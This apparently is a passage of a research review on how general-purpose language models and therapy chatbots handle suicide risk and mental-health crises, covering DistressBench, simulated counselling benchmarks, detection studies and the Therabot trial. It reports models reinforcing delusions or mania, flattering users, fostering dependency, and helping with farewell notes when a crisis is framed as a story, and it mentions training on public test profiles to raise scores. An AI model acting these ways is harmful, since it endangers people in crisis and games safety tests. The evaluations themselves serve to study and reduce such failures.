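A model can also fail someone by withdrawing. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-2-32b, an open model that scores about the same as GPT-4o mini on academic benchmarks. Forty-three clinicians and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, one at a time. They assessed 829 replies for qualities such as empathy, naming the risk and inviting the client to say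 more.

The model became less likely to invite further conversation as the signs of risk accumulated. It also often failed to name the risk, which a client could take as dismissal. Each message added one risk factor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rising risk from the effect of a longer conversation. It also tested only one model, so others may behave differently.

Models can differ widely in how often they give harmful replies. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues collected replies from five models to 2,046 messages that suggested a mental health crisis, and an automated judge rated the replies. GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies markedly more often than GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, which rarely did.

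GPT-5 nano is the smallest model in its series, so a low rate of harm evidently doesn't require a developer's most capable model. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues emphasise safety work over model size. But GPT-5 nano is also newer than GPT-4o mini, and five models are too few to separate the effect of safety work from that of general progress.

By 2026, leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but still had difficulty when the signs of risk were subtle, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), which reports on tests of six models by the company Mpathic. A service also needs to know whether a reply contains the help that a person in danger needs, which a test that looks only for dangerous answers can't show.

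### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which the AI data company Scale AI released in October 2026, measures that help. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. Each conversation has its own rubric, and the 6,901 criteria are weighted from 1 to 20 by how much each matters in that conversation.

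The test covered 25 models, and each went through every conversation three times. Three automated judges decided by majority whether the model's last reply met each criterion. The score is

S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Here is a short rubric for a student who writes that everything feels heavy and there is no point in trying. The first two criteria and their weights come from a sample that Rein and colleagues provide, and the rest are invented:

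- acknowledges the pain without treating hopelessness as a fact: 12
- gives the number of the US crisis line, 988: 18
- asks whether the student is thinking of suicide: 16
- suggests something that could reduce the distress tonight: 10
- contains no harmful suggestion: 8

The weights add up to 64. A reply that does everything except give the crisis line's number scores 46/64, or 72%. A reply that meets the first four criteria but also makes a harmful suggestion scores 56/64, or 88%. A reply can score high and still be unsafe, so the results for each kind of criterion matter as well as the total.

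The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, so a reply can meet nearly all the criteria. But the clinicians could see the rubric and were usually revising a model's draft, so their score doesn't measure how well they would do under the same conditions as the models.

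A model also drafted most of the rubrics. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added 1,731 of their own, so the rubrics largely reflect their judgement. The model still influenced which subjects the rubrics covered, because it was instructed to write one criterion of each of the seven kinds below.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that the model is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |
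| De-escalation, or steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Crisis services and other practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Recognising the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Compassion without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Avoiding shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |

The median model nearly always avoided harm and lecturing but met fewer than half of the de-escalation criteria. A test that checked only for dangerous replies would have missed most of the differences between models.

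The 8.3% for disclaimers is the lowest figure but not the most worrying. Disclaimers appear in almost every rubric because of the drafting instructions, and the clinicians gave them only about 5% of the weight. Leaving them out raises the models' scores by at most 3.9 points and doesn't change their ranking.

### How far automated judges agree with clinicians

These scores are only useful if the automated judges apply the criteria as clinicians would. Rein and colleagues had three clinicians grade the same replies to 75 of the conversations. On average, two clinicians gave the same verdict on 83.4% of the criteria. Since most verdicts were "met", they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (83.4 − 54) ÷ (100 − 54), or 0.64. The judges' majority verdict had an average kappa of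 0.73 with the individual clinicians, higher than the clinicians had with one another.

This doesn't make the judges better than clinicians, because taking the majority of three verdicts reduces the effect of individual mistakes, and it does the same for clinicians. When Rein and colleagues compared the judges with the clinicians' majority verdict, kappa rose to 0.82. Three other judges were stricter by 4.5 points on average but ranked the 25 models in nearly the same order.

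Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found similar agreement for an automated suicide-safety test built by Spring Health, a mental health company. Clinicians at the company rated 90 simulated conversations for safety. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they agreed with one another at 0.77, and an automated judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the test, reports agreement of 0.78 between automated judges. The clinicians had mixed views of how realistic the simulated users were, so the agreement may not carry over to real conversations.

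In DistressBench, clinicians agreed most often on whether a reply contained something specific, such as a crisis line. They agreed least often on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress, giving the same verdict on 75.1% of those criteria. The instructions didn't say whether a reply had to name the distress or could just act on it, and a criterion that vague can cause disagreement even among experts.

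Clinicians hardly agreed when Rein and colleagues asked them whether they would send a particular reply (agreement was only 0.05). By each clinician's own marking, the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, and those they wouldn't send met 58.2%. The automated judges can apply a clinical checklist about as consistently as clinicians do, but there is only weak evidence that meeting more criteria makes a reply better. A university using the test would need to decide which criteria a reply must meet.

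### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A reply can recognise a crisis and still omit the help it calls for. Models met every recognition criterion in 36,337 of the graded conversations. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), they missed at least one criterion about practical resources, such as a particular crisis service or a safety step. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest. When the clinicians graded the smaller sample, the rate was similar, at 38.0%.

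A model can miss one of these criteria and still offer some help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the 12,824 conversations and found that 94.5% included some route to human help, though 18% had none in the final reply. The other 5.5% had no route at all, which works out to about 2% of all conversations with a recognised crisis (0.353 × 0.055). That rate is serious for a crisis service, but it is far lower than a third of the people in danger being left without help.

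The final-reply rule makes models look somewhat worse. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, an earlier reply had suggested a way to get help that the final reply didn't repeat. A counsellor might reasonably mention a crisis line once and then keep listening. But a person whose danger becomes clear only in their last message may need to see the number again.

Rein and colleagues cite a separate evaluation of ten general models on Spring Health's test. The models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. Spring Health's test and DistressBench use different conversations, rubrics and judges, so DistressBench's design probably doesn't explain the weakness.

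### Which reply the models prefer

A model could score low because it can't recognise what the clinicians want, or because it can but writes something else by default. To find out which, Rein and colleagues took criteria that a model had failed and, for each one, paired the model's reply with a clinician's reply that met it. They asked the model which reply was better to send, without saying who had written each. Separately, they told it the criterion and asked which reply met it.

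Among the 21 models in the final analysis, 85.0% of the lost weight was on criteria that the model could apply when told, but it didn't prefer the reply that met them. Another 4.1% was on criteria where the model couldn't tell which reply met them. For the remaining 11%, the model preferred the clinician's reply to its own.

If so little of the loss comes from failing to understand the criteria, a more capable model won't necessarily do better. Its developer may have to change what the model treats as a good reply. Telling the model what to include might also help, but identifying what is missing doesn't guarantee a better reply. Rein and colleagues took 300 cases where a model had chosen the clinician's reply over its own and named what its own lacked, then asked it to write a new one. The new reply met the relevant criterion only 53.2% of the time.

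Part of the preference may be a matter of style. Models chose the clinician's reply in 10.4% of comparisons, but they chose a reply from another model that met the same criterion in 34.0%. They also often defended what they had left out, including in 39.4% of their explanations for comparisons about practical resources. The omission may sometimes be right, for instance if a student has just said that a crisis line was no help. The experiment can't settle this, because it recorded the models' preferences and not the effect of either reply on a person.

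### The ranking and general capability

The table gives all 25 scores, grouped by developer.

| Developer | Models and scores (%) |
|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2: 88.4; Muse Spark 1.3: 84.9; Muse Glimmer 30B: 80.6; Llama 4 Maverick: 41.2 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling: 78.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 Max: 77.6; Qwen3.7 Plus: 72.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra: 76.4; GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.6; GPT-5.6 Luna: 72.7; GPT-OSS 120B: 63.7 |
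| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 75.2; Kimi K3: 73.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1: 71.6; Claude Opus 4.8: 71.4; Claude Fable 5: 69.4; Claude Sonnet 5: 68.0 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 71.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash: 69.7; V4 Pro: 69.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 68.9; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 68.8; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 66.9 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large: 59.1; Mistral Large 3: 58.8 |

Large differences in general capability probably still matter. Llama 4 Maverick, which came out in early 2025, ranks last by a wide margin, mainly because it often failed to recognise that the user was in crisis. It met 20.2% of the recognition criteria, compared with 82.5% for the median model.

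Among stronger models, general capability seems to be a poor guide to performance on DistressBench. Fable 5.1 was only two points behind GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's general index, but it came twelfth on DistressBench. Three of the models also have scores for medical understanding on HealthBench Professional, where they ranked in the order Fable 5.1, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max. Their order on DistressBench is the reverse. This is weak evidence, because with only three models it would happen by chance one time in six.

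A model's developer seems to predict its score better. The three Google models score within 2 points of one another, the four Anthropic models within 4, and the three GPT-5.6 models within 4. Meta's three Muse models have the top three scores, though one of them, Muse Glimmer 30B, is a small model, judging by its name. The contingent reading of the general factor would predict this pattern, since a developer's work on replies to distress would benefit all its models. But models from one developer also share much of their other training, so the pattern doesn't prove that explanation.

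Newer versions don't always do better. Muse Spark 1.3 scored below Muse Spark 1.2, and Kimi K3 scored below Kimi K2.6, both here and on the mental health questions of HealthBench-Psych. Fable 5.1 scored higher overall than Fable 5, by 71.6% to 69.4%, but only because it answered more often. Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for Fable 5.1, and each empty reply scored zero. In the 668 conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5 scored 74.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 72.6%, a difference too large to put down to chance.

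The empty replies seem to come from a filter somewhere between the model and the user. Fable 5 returned them in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with escalating agitation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. For an agitated student, a slightly weaker reply from Fable 5.1 would be better than no reply. The university could easily miss this problem if it compared only the replies it received. People who use the model through a different service may not encounter the filter.

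Muse Spark 1.2's lead also depends partly on length. Its median reply is 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. After adjustment for length, it falls from first place to seventh, behind models including two from the GPT-5.6 family. The adjustment may overcorrect, because a safety plan takes up space. But a frightened student may not read 747 words to find a phone number, and chatbots lose points under Spring Health's rubric for presenting resources in an overwhelming way.

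## Long counselling conversations, simulated and transcribed

DistressBench grades one reply, usually after one or three messages from the user. But a student may write to a chat service for an hour, and replies that clinicians would each accept can still add up to a harmful conversation. Suppose a student with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether a door handle could have infected her. The model truthfully reassures her, but the relief makes her more likely to ask again, and by the tenth time the reassurance is helping to keep the disorder going. A counsellor would notice the pattern and help her tolerate the doubt instead.

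*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes such loops for several conditions. Enthusiasm for a manic person's plans may encourage them to sleep even less, and telling a depressed person that avoiding friends is understandable may lead them to withdraw further. *It is the journey not the destination* adds that people can deteriorate without receiving any overtly unsafe reply, for example because they lose sleep or stop seeing others. Grading each reply separately would miss these effects.

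### How a simulated session works

Letting dozens of untested models talk to people in crisis would be unethical, so researchers usually simulate the conversations with three language models. One plays the client, following a written profile, the second is the model being tested, and the third scores the finished transcript. The simulated client responds to what the tested model writes, unlike a fixed set of questions, so a poor early reply can affect everything that follows.

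Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind, *MindEval*, at the health company Sword Health. They worked with clinical psychologists to create 50 fictional patients, about half with severe depression or anxiety. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the patients. Each session lasted 20 turns, counting both sides, or roughly 20 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the whole session from 1 to 6 on clinical competence, ethics, responsiveness to the patient, the therapeutic relationship, and faults typical of AI, such as wordiness.

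| Model | Reasons before replying | Average score (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 3.83 |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 3.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 3.68 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 3.60 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | No | 3.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 3.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 3.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 3.05 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 2.86 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Yes | 2.82 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | No | 2.45 |
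| Qwen3 4B Instruct | No | 2.16 |

Pombal and colleagues conclude that neither size nor reasoning guarantees a better score. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored higher than the 27-billion-parameter version. The top four models all reason before replying, but so do two of the bottom four, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 0.66 points lower than the version without reasoning.

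The table also contains evidence for the university's inference. The larger model scored higher in five of the six same-family pairs formed by the Gemma models and the Qwen models without reasoning. In the sixth, the smaller model led by 0.08 points, whereas the largest Qwen3 model scored 1.32 points higher than the smallest. The four highest-scoring models were also among the most capable available in 2025. General capability therefore predicted the scores fairly well across the whole range, but not reliably between models of similar capability.

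A score below 4 is harder to interpret because no human therapists took the test for comparison. Pombal and colleagues take it as a sign that even frontier models are probably unsuitable for mental health work. Psychologists also disagreed about which of two models had done better with the same patient. Each agreed with the average of their colleagues in 59% to 68% of comparisons, and the automated judge agreed with the psychologists' average in 67%. Averaging over 50 patients makes the ranking more reliable than any one comparison.

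The psychologists' comments explain some of the low scores. The models wrote more than ten sentences per turn on average, and one model offered four options to a severely depressed patient with little energy. One psychologist thought that most of the conversations encouraged dependency, because the model produced all the solutions without first asking for the patient's ideas. When Pombal and colleagues told the models to write fewer than four sentences per turn, average scores rose, although the best scores fell. Models did slightly worse with severely ill patients, and scores dropped considerably on every criterion when sessions lasted 40 turns instead of 20.

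### General models against models trained for counselling

If counselling were a wholly separate skill, models trained for it should do better than general ones. *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Chinese with 500 simulated clients based on published counselling cases. GPT-4o scored the sessions on three scales from counselling research.

| Model | Type | Counselling skills (1 to 5) | Empathic understanding (−3 to 3) |
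|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | General, reasoning | 4.39 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o | General | 3.81 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 3.78 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 3.72 | 1.63 |
| CPsyCounX | Trained for counselling | 3.52 | 1.68 |
| MeChat | Trained for counselling | 3.45 | 1.44 |

DeepSeek-R1 was clearly ahead on both measures, and even the small Llama model scored higher on counselling skills than the two specialised models. Like the tests of specialised medical tools, these results favour general capability. But the specialised models came from research projects with far fewer resources than DeepSeek-R1's developers have, so their scores don't show the limit of what counselling training can achieve. Increasing Llama's size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added only 0.06 points to its skills score.

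All six models were weak at confronting clients. When a client contradicted himself or avoided the subject, most models kept the conversation pleasant instead of pointing it out. This is another case where the agreeableness that makes single replies popular hinders counselling.

### How realistic simulated clients are

One psychologist who worked on MindEval wrote that the simulated patient "often felt too easy to work with". It shared information quickly and accepted suggestions at once. If real clients are less cooperative, these tests' scores are probably too high, and the tests don't measure how well a model can gain a reluctant person's trust.

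In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) measured how simulated depressed patients differ from people. They built 14 simulators by combining seven language models with two published methods for simulating patients, then compared the simulated conversations with human conversations about depression.

| Feature | Human patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
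| Leaving the "stuck" stage of their story | More than 40% still in it throughout the first 16 turns | Most move on from about the third turn |
| Mood during the conversation | Varied, often neutral | Steady change from negative to positive |
| Range of vocabulary | Lower, with large differences between people | Higher and nearly uniform |

A simulated patient who cheers up after three or four turns makes almost any counsellor look effective. Hoang and colleagues also asked 20 mental health professionals which of two simulated conversations seemed more like a real patient, and the majority's choice matched the benchmark's ranking in about 92% of cases. The professionals compared only simulators at least four places apart in the ranking, so this result doesn't show that the ranking is right about smaller differences. The human conversations came from actors and paid volunteers, not real therapy,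 because privacy rules make genuine sessions hard to obtain.

Larger models did not reliably make more realistic patients. The best simulator used Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 20B was more realistic than GPT-OSS 120B with both methods. Hoang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are too coherent and self-aware to imitate someone who is struggling to explain what is wrong.

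Careful instructions make simulated clients somewhat more realistic. For CARE-Bench, ten psychologists talked with the simulated clients and wrote an average of five rules for each, such as stubbornly objecting to suggestions at first. On a seven-point scale, the rules raised ratings of authenticity from 5.85 to 6.25. Ratings of how much the clients challenged the counsellor rose only from 3.83 to 4.08, the lowest of the six measures.

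MindEval's ranking did not depend much on which model played the patient. When GPT-5 took over the role, 57 of the 66 pairs of tested models stayed in the same order. But both simulated patients may have been too cooperative in the same way, and in Oxford's medical trial, simulated patients predicted poorly what real people would find difficult.

### Detecting a suicidal statement after 200 turns

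Real transcripts avoid some of these problems. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) tested how well models detect suicidal thoughts as a conversation gets longer. They preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plans before carrying it out. Clinicians checked 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not. The researchers inserted these into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, at points ranging from the start to 200 turns in. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians to classify each statement.

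They scored the answers with F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose that 20 statements express suicidal thoughts. Someone who detects 18 of them and raises four false alarms gets an F1 score of 36/(36 + 4 + 2), or 0.86. Someone who detects only 15 but raises no false alarms gets 30/(30 + 0 + 5), which is also 0.86. Despite the equal scores, a crisis service would usually prefer the first person, because a missed case can lead to a death, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary question.

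The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Models from every family got worse as the conversation went on, but eight of the nine proprietary models still did better than the clinicians at 200 turns. Larger and newer models scored higher, though their scores also fell.

These results support the university's inference more than the study's title suggests. The best general models were better than clinicians at detecting suicidal thoughts in text, even in the conditions where models performed worst. The human average is uncertain because there were only eight clinicians. Clinicians also rarely have to judge statements from a transcript without hearing the person, though the models didn't hear the person either.

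The decline still matters because a short test would overestimate how well a model performs late in a conversation. Kalinich and colleagues tested the 12 best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns and found that length alone did not explain the decline. Scores also depended on what the conversation contained, and fell most when the earlier text was adversarial.

Repeating the instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in therapy transcripts, which recovered 89% of the loss. In the adversarial context the gain was 0.08, or 38% of the loss. The models could evidently still recognise suicidal thoughts in therapy transcripts, since a reminder restored most of the lost performance. A chat service could therefore repeat its instructions automatically and periodically, or have a second model check each message separately.

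Kalinich and colleagues made the task easier than counselling in an important way by telling the models to look for suicidal thoughts. The scores therefore measure how well models detect these thoughts when told to, rather than whether they look for them unprompted. In DistressBench, models often recognised a crisis but left out some of the help it called for, and a model with an F1 of 0.95 at detecting suicidal thoughts could do the same.

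### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Researchers can replay real conversations to study what models do without such instructions. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Each test gives a new model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and records its reply. Later tests do not include that reply. An automated judge checks for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings or discouraging self-harm.

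The main test used excerpts of up to 20 messages. When the researchers added the preceding 350 messages, the share of replies to suicidal thoughts that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Long conversations therefore affected conduct as well as detection. GPT-5.4 also gave delusional replies more often with more context, only partly because the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

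Replaying transcripts avoids the problem of unrealistic clients, but the user can't respond to the new model, so a reply that would have calmed the person down in the first few minutes has no effect on the next message. The tested model also has to continue from replies it might never have written. Moore and colleagues selected the excerpts because they were harmful, which makes the original replies look unusually bad. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate of delusional replies was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Comparisons between new models are fairer because the models all get the same excerpts.

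### Crises in 50,000 simulated conversations

Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, published the largest independent evaluation of this kind in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 fictional users and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many of them were difficult edge cases. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Transluce made the fictional users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with their models.

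The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support.

The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the percentages aren't rates in ordinary use, because the fictional users were in crisis and often unusually hard to handle. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, because the companies had removed them from their consumer apps, which may have had other safeguards. For the newest models, it found that the apps added banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the developer interface. A university that built its service on that interface would have to add crisis resources itself.

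The remaining failures often occurred when the user presented the crisis as a practical or creative task. A student who writes that she wants to die will probably get a careful reply, but if she asks for help with a short story in which a student says goodbye to her flatmates, the model may simply improve the story, even when earlier messages suggest the story is about her. Some models also helped write farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), replies increasingly contain both a suggestion to seek support and the harmful material the user requested. Such replies would get full marks on a test that only checks whether they mention a crisis line.

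Transluce treats creative writing about suicide as a grey area. Many people write about suicide without being in danger, and a model that refused them all would be unhelpful and perhaps insulting. Noticing when a story has stopped being fiction is difficult and takes some understanding of the whole conversation.

*VERA-MH*, the suicide-safety test from Spring Health, also assesses whole conversations. A language model plays 100 fictional users, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. The judge then answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot detects a possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, remains supportive and is honest about the limits of AI. In each area, the judge checks for the most serious faults first and stops at the first one it finds, so the developer can see exactly what went wrong.

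The fictional users in early versions wrote several paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Spring Health changed their instructions, and many now leave in apparent frustration when the chatbot stops being useful. In their validation study, Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians how realistic these users were. Clinicians may not be the best judges of this, because they know how clients talk in therapy, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

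*VERA-MH* reports that testing one provider costs about $220, so the university could run the test on its own system, with its own instructions to the model. However, the fictional users reflect American life. Their profiles are also public, so a developer could train a model on them and raise its score without making it much safer for other users. The test covers only safety, so a model could pass without being good at counselling.

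### General progress and training for crises

The models that did best in these tests are newer and more capable than the others, and their developers have also trained them specifically for conversations about mental health. OpenAI worked with mental health experts on ChatGPT's replies, and Anthropic told Axios that it had invested in "expert-informed training" and in classifiers that recognise signs of crisis. A comparison of old and new models therefore measures the combined effect of general progress and this targeted work. To separate the two, a developer would have to train four models. The failure rates below are invented.

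| | Without crisis training | With crisis training |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 75% | 40% |
| More capable model | 65% | 10% |

The evaluations mostly compare the top-left cell of this table with the bottom-right cell, a fall of 65 points. In this example, greater capability alone accounts for 10 points and crisis training alone for 35. The other 20 require both, because the same training improves the more capable model more. If real models behaved like this, the university would be wrong either to rely on capability alone or to treat it as irrelevant.

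No developer has published such an experiment, but some comparisons change one factor while holding the other roughly constant. OpenAI's October 2025 update sharply improved replies about psychosis without a new generation of model, which is evidence about crisis training. The model in TherapyGym became safer only when its training penalised unsafe replies.

Comparing models of different sizes from the same family helps show the effect of capability, since they probably had similar crisis training. In DelusionEval, 18.0% of GPT-5.4 nano's replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 11.2% for the larger GPT-5.4 mini and 15.6% for the full GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 64.1% against 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal bond with the user more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did (27.0% against 13.6%), though these two models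 are also from different releases. Overall, the larger models did not consistently show these behaviours less often.

An even closer comparison tests GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort. High effort lowered its rate of delusional replies by 2.6 points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 5.5-point fall to a slight rise. Reasoning can also help a model justify a bad reply. In one conversation, Qwen3.5 reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story the user's love made it alive.

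The history of OpenAI's models is also evidence against general progress as the main cause. The rate of delusional replies rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4, released after the company worked with mental health experts. In 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models generally behaved better, but Grok 4 had the highest average risk of all, above its predecessor, Grok 3. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the later published version of that work, adds a validation study with clinicians.

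A counsellor must also help people in danger, not just avoid harming them. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, flattered users least of all the models in DelusionEval, in 9.9% of cases. Yet it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the cases where that was called for, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A model can easily avoid endorsing a delusion by giving a flat or evasive reply, but to help someone in danger it has to understand what they mean. Kalinich and colleagues' results suggest that this understanding improves with model size and in newer versions. General capability may therefore matter more for noticing a crisis than for avoiding excessive agreement with the user.

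Behaviour that developers have not yet worked on can also help separate the two causes. If general capability made models safer, they should also be better at handling disguised crises, such as the story about the flatmates. Transluce found that failures remain concentrated in tasks like these, which fits the targeted-training explanation. The evidence is not decisive, because such cases are also harder to recognise and experts disagree more about the right response.

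Outsiders could run the missing experiment with open models. They could take a small and a large model from the same family and train a copy of each on the same crisis conversations, leaving creative and practical tasks out of the training. They would then test all four models on long conversations, including some with disguised crises. If the untrained large model handled the disguised crises better than the untrained small one, the university would have a good reason to prefer capable models. If only the trained copies improved, and only on the kinds of crisis in their training, the university would need to know what each developer had trained for.

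## Counselling trials and records of real use

To learn whether talking to a model helps people, researchers have to follow real clients, because a simulated client can't recover or get worse. Ideally, they would run a trial that gives the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the clients.

### The Therabot trial

A team at Dartmouth College ran the best-known trial of this kind, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 210 adults through a national Meta advertising campaign. Participants had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to receive a chatbot called Therabot on their phones, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For the next four weeks, the Therabot group could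 still use the chatbot but got no prompts.

National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that the Therabot group's average score on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in four weeks, compared with 2.6 for the waiting list. After eight weeks, the drops were 7.9 and 4.2 points. At four weeks, the Therabot group had also improved more than the waiting list on anxiety, by 0.84 standard deviations, and on concerns about weight, by 0.82. Most of these gains remained at eight weeks. Only seven people dropped out.

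A fall of at least 5 points on the depression questionnaire is clinically meaningful. If individual changes followed a bell curve, about 57% of the Therabot group and 35% of the waiting list would have improved that much in four weeks. An extra 22 or so people improving in every hundred would be a valuable result for almost any treatment.

But Therabot's developers had put more than 100,000 hours of human work into it and fine-tuned its language model on mental health dialogues curated by experts. In a passage quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Heinz and colleagues contrast it with existing companion chatbots, which they write "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". The trial is therefore evidence that a language model can help people after a lot of specialised work, but the university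 can't infer from it whether the model that leads a general index would help them too.

Staff also read every reply after Therabot had sent it. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total, so staff intervened roughly once per thousand messages, or about once for every four participants. Some of the safety concerns may have come from what a participant wrote rather than from a bad reply. Even so, a service that nobody supervises at night might not get the same results.

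### What a waiting list leaves out

People on the waiting list also improved. Many people sign up for treatment when they feel at their worst, and some get better without it. Comparing the two groups removes this natural recovery and leaves a difference of 3.5 points on the depression questionnaire.

That difference reflects more than the chatbot's skill. The Therabot group got a daily reminder to think about their problems, expected to be helped, and knew which group they were in when they filled in the questionnaires. People who know they are waiting for treatment may also put off helping themselves in other ways, which would make the chatbot look better.

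The trial cannot show how Therabot compares with a diary or a human therapist, because nobody in it kept a diary or saw a therapist as part of the experiment. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot. If keeping a diary with the same daily reminders would have lowered them by 5 points and a therapist would have lowered them by 9, Therabot was slightly better than a diary and much worse than a therapist. But the trial would have produced the same numbers if the diary would have achieved 3 points and the therapist 6, in which case Therabot matched the therapist.

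Participants rated their relationship with Therabot about as highly as outpatients in other research rated theirs with a therapist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) stresses this finding. But the two groups were different people in different circumstances, and a client can like a therapist without getting better.

To show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist, researchers would have to assign people randomly to one or the other and decide beforehand how large a shortfall they would accept. If the two treatments really are equal, a trial with a standard 80% chance of showing it needs about

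n = 15.7 × (σ/m)²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes and m is the largest acceptable shortfall. The changes in the Therabot trial had a standard deviation of about 6 points. With a shortfall of 2 points, n is 15.7 × 9, or 141, so researchers would need 282 participants and would have to pay for 141 courses of therapy. A waiting list costs nothing, which helps explain why it is so common.

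Other features of the trial limit what it shows. About 27% of the participants were already having treatment, roughly 60% had a degree, and all had responded to an advertisement for an AI study. Eight weeks is also short for depression, which often comes back.

### ChatGPT against a therapy chatbot

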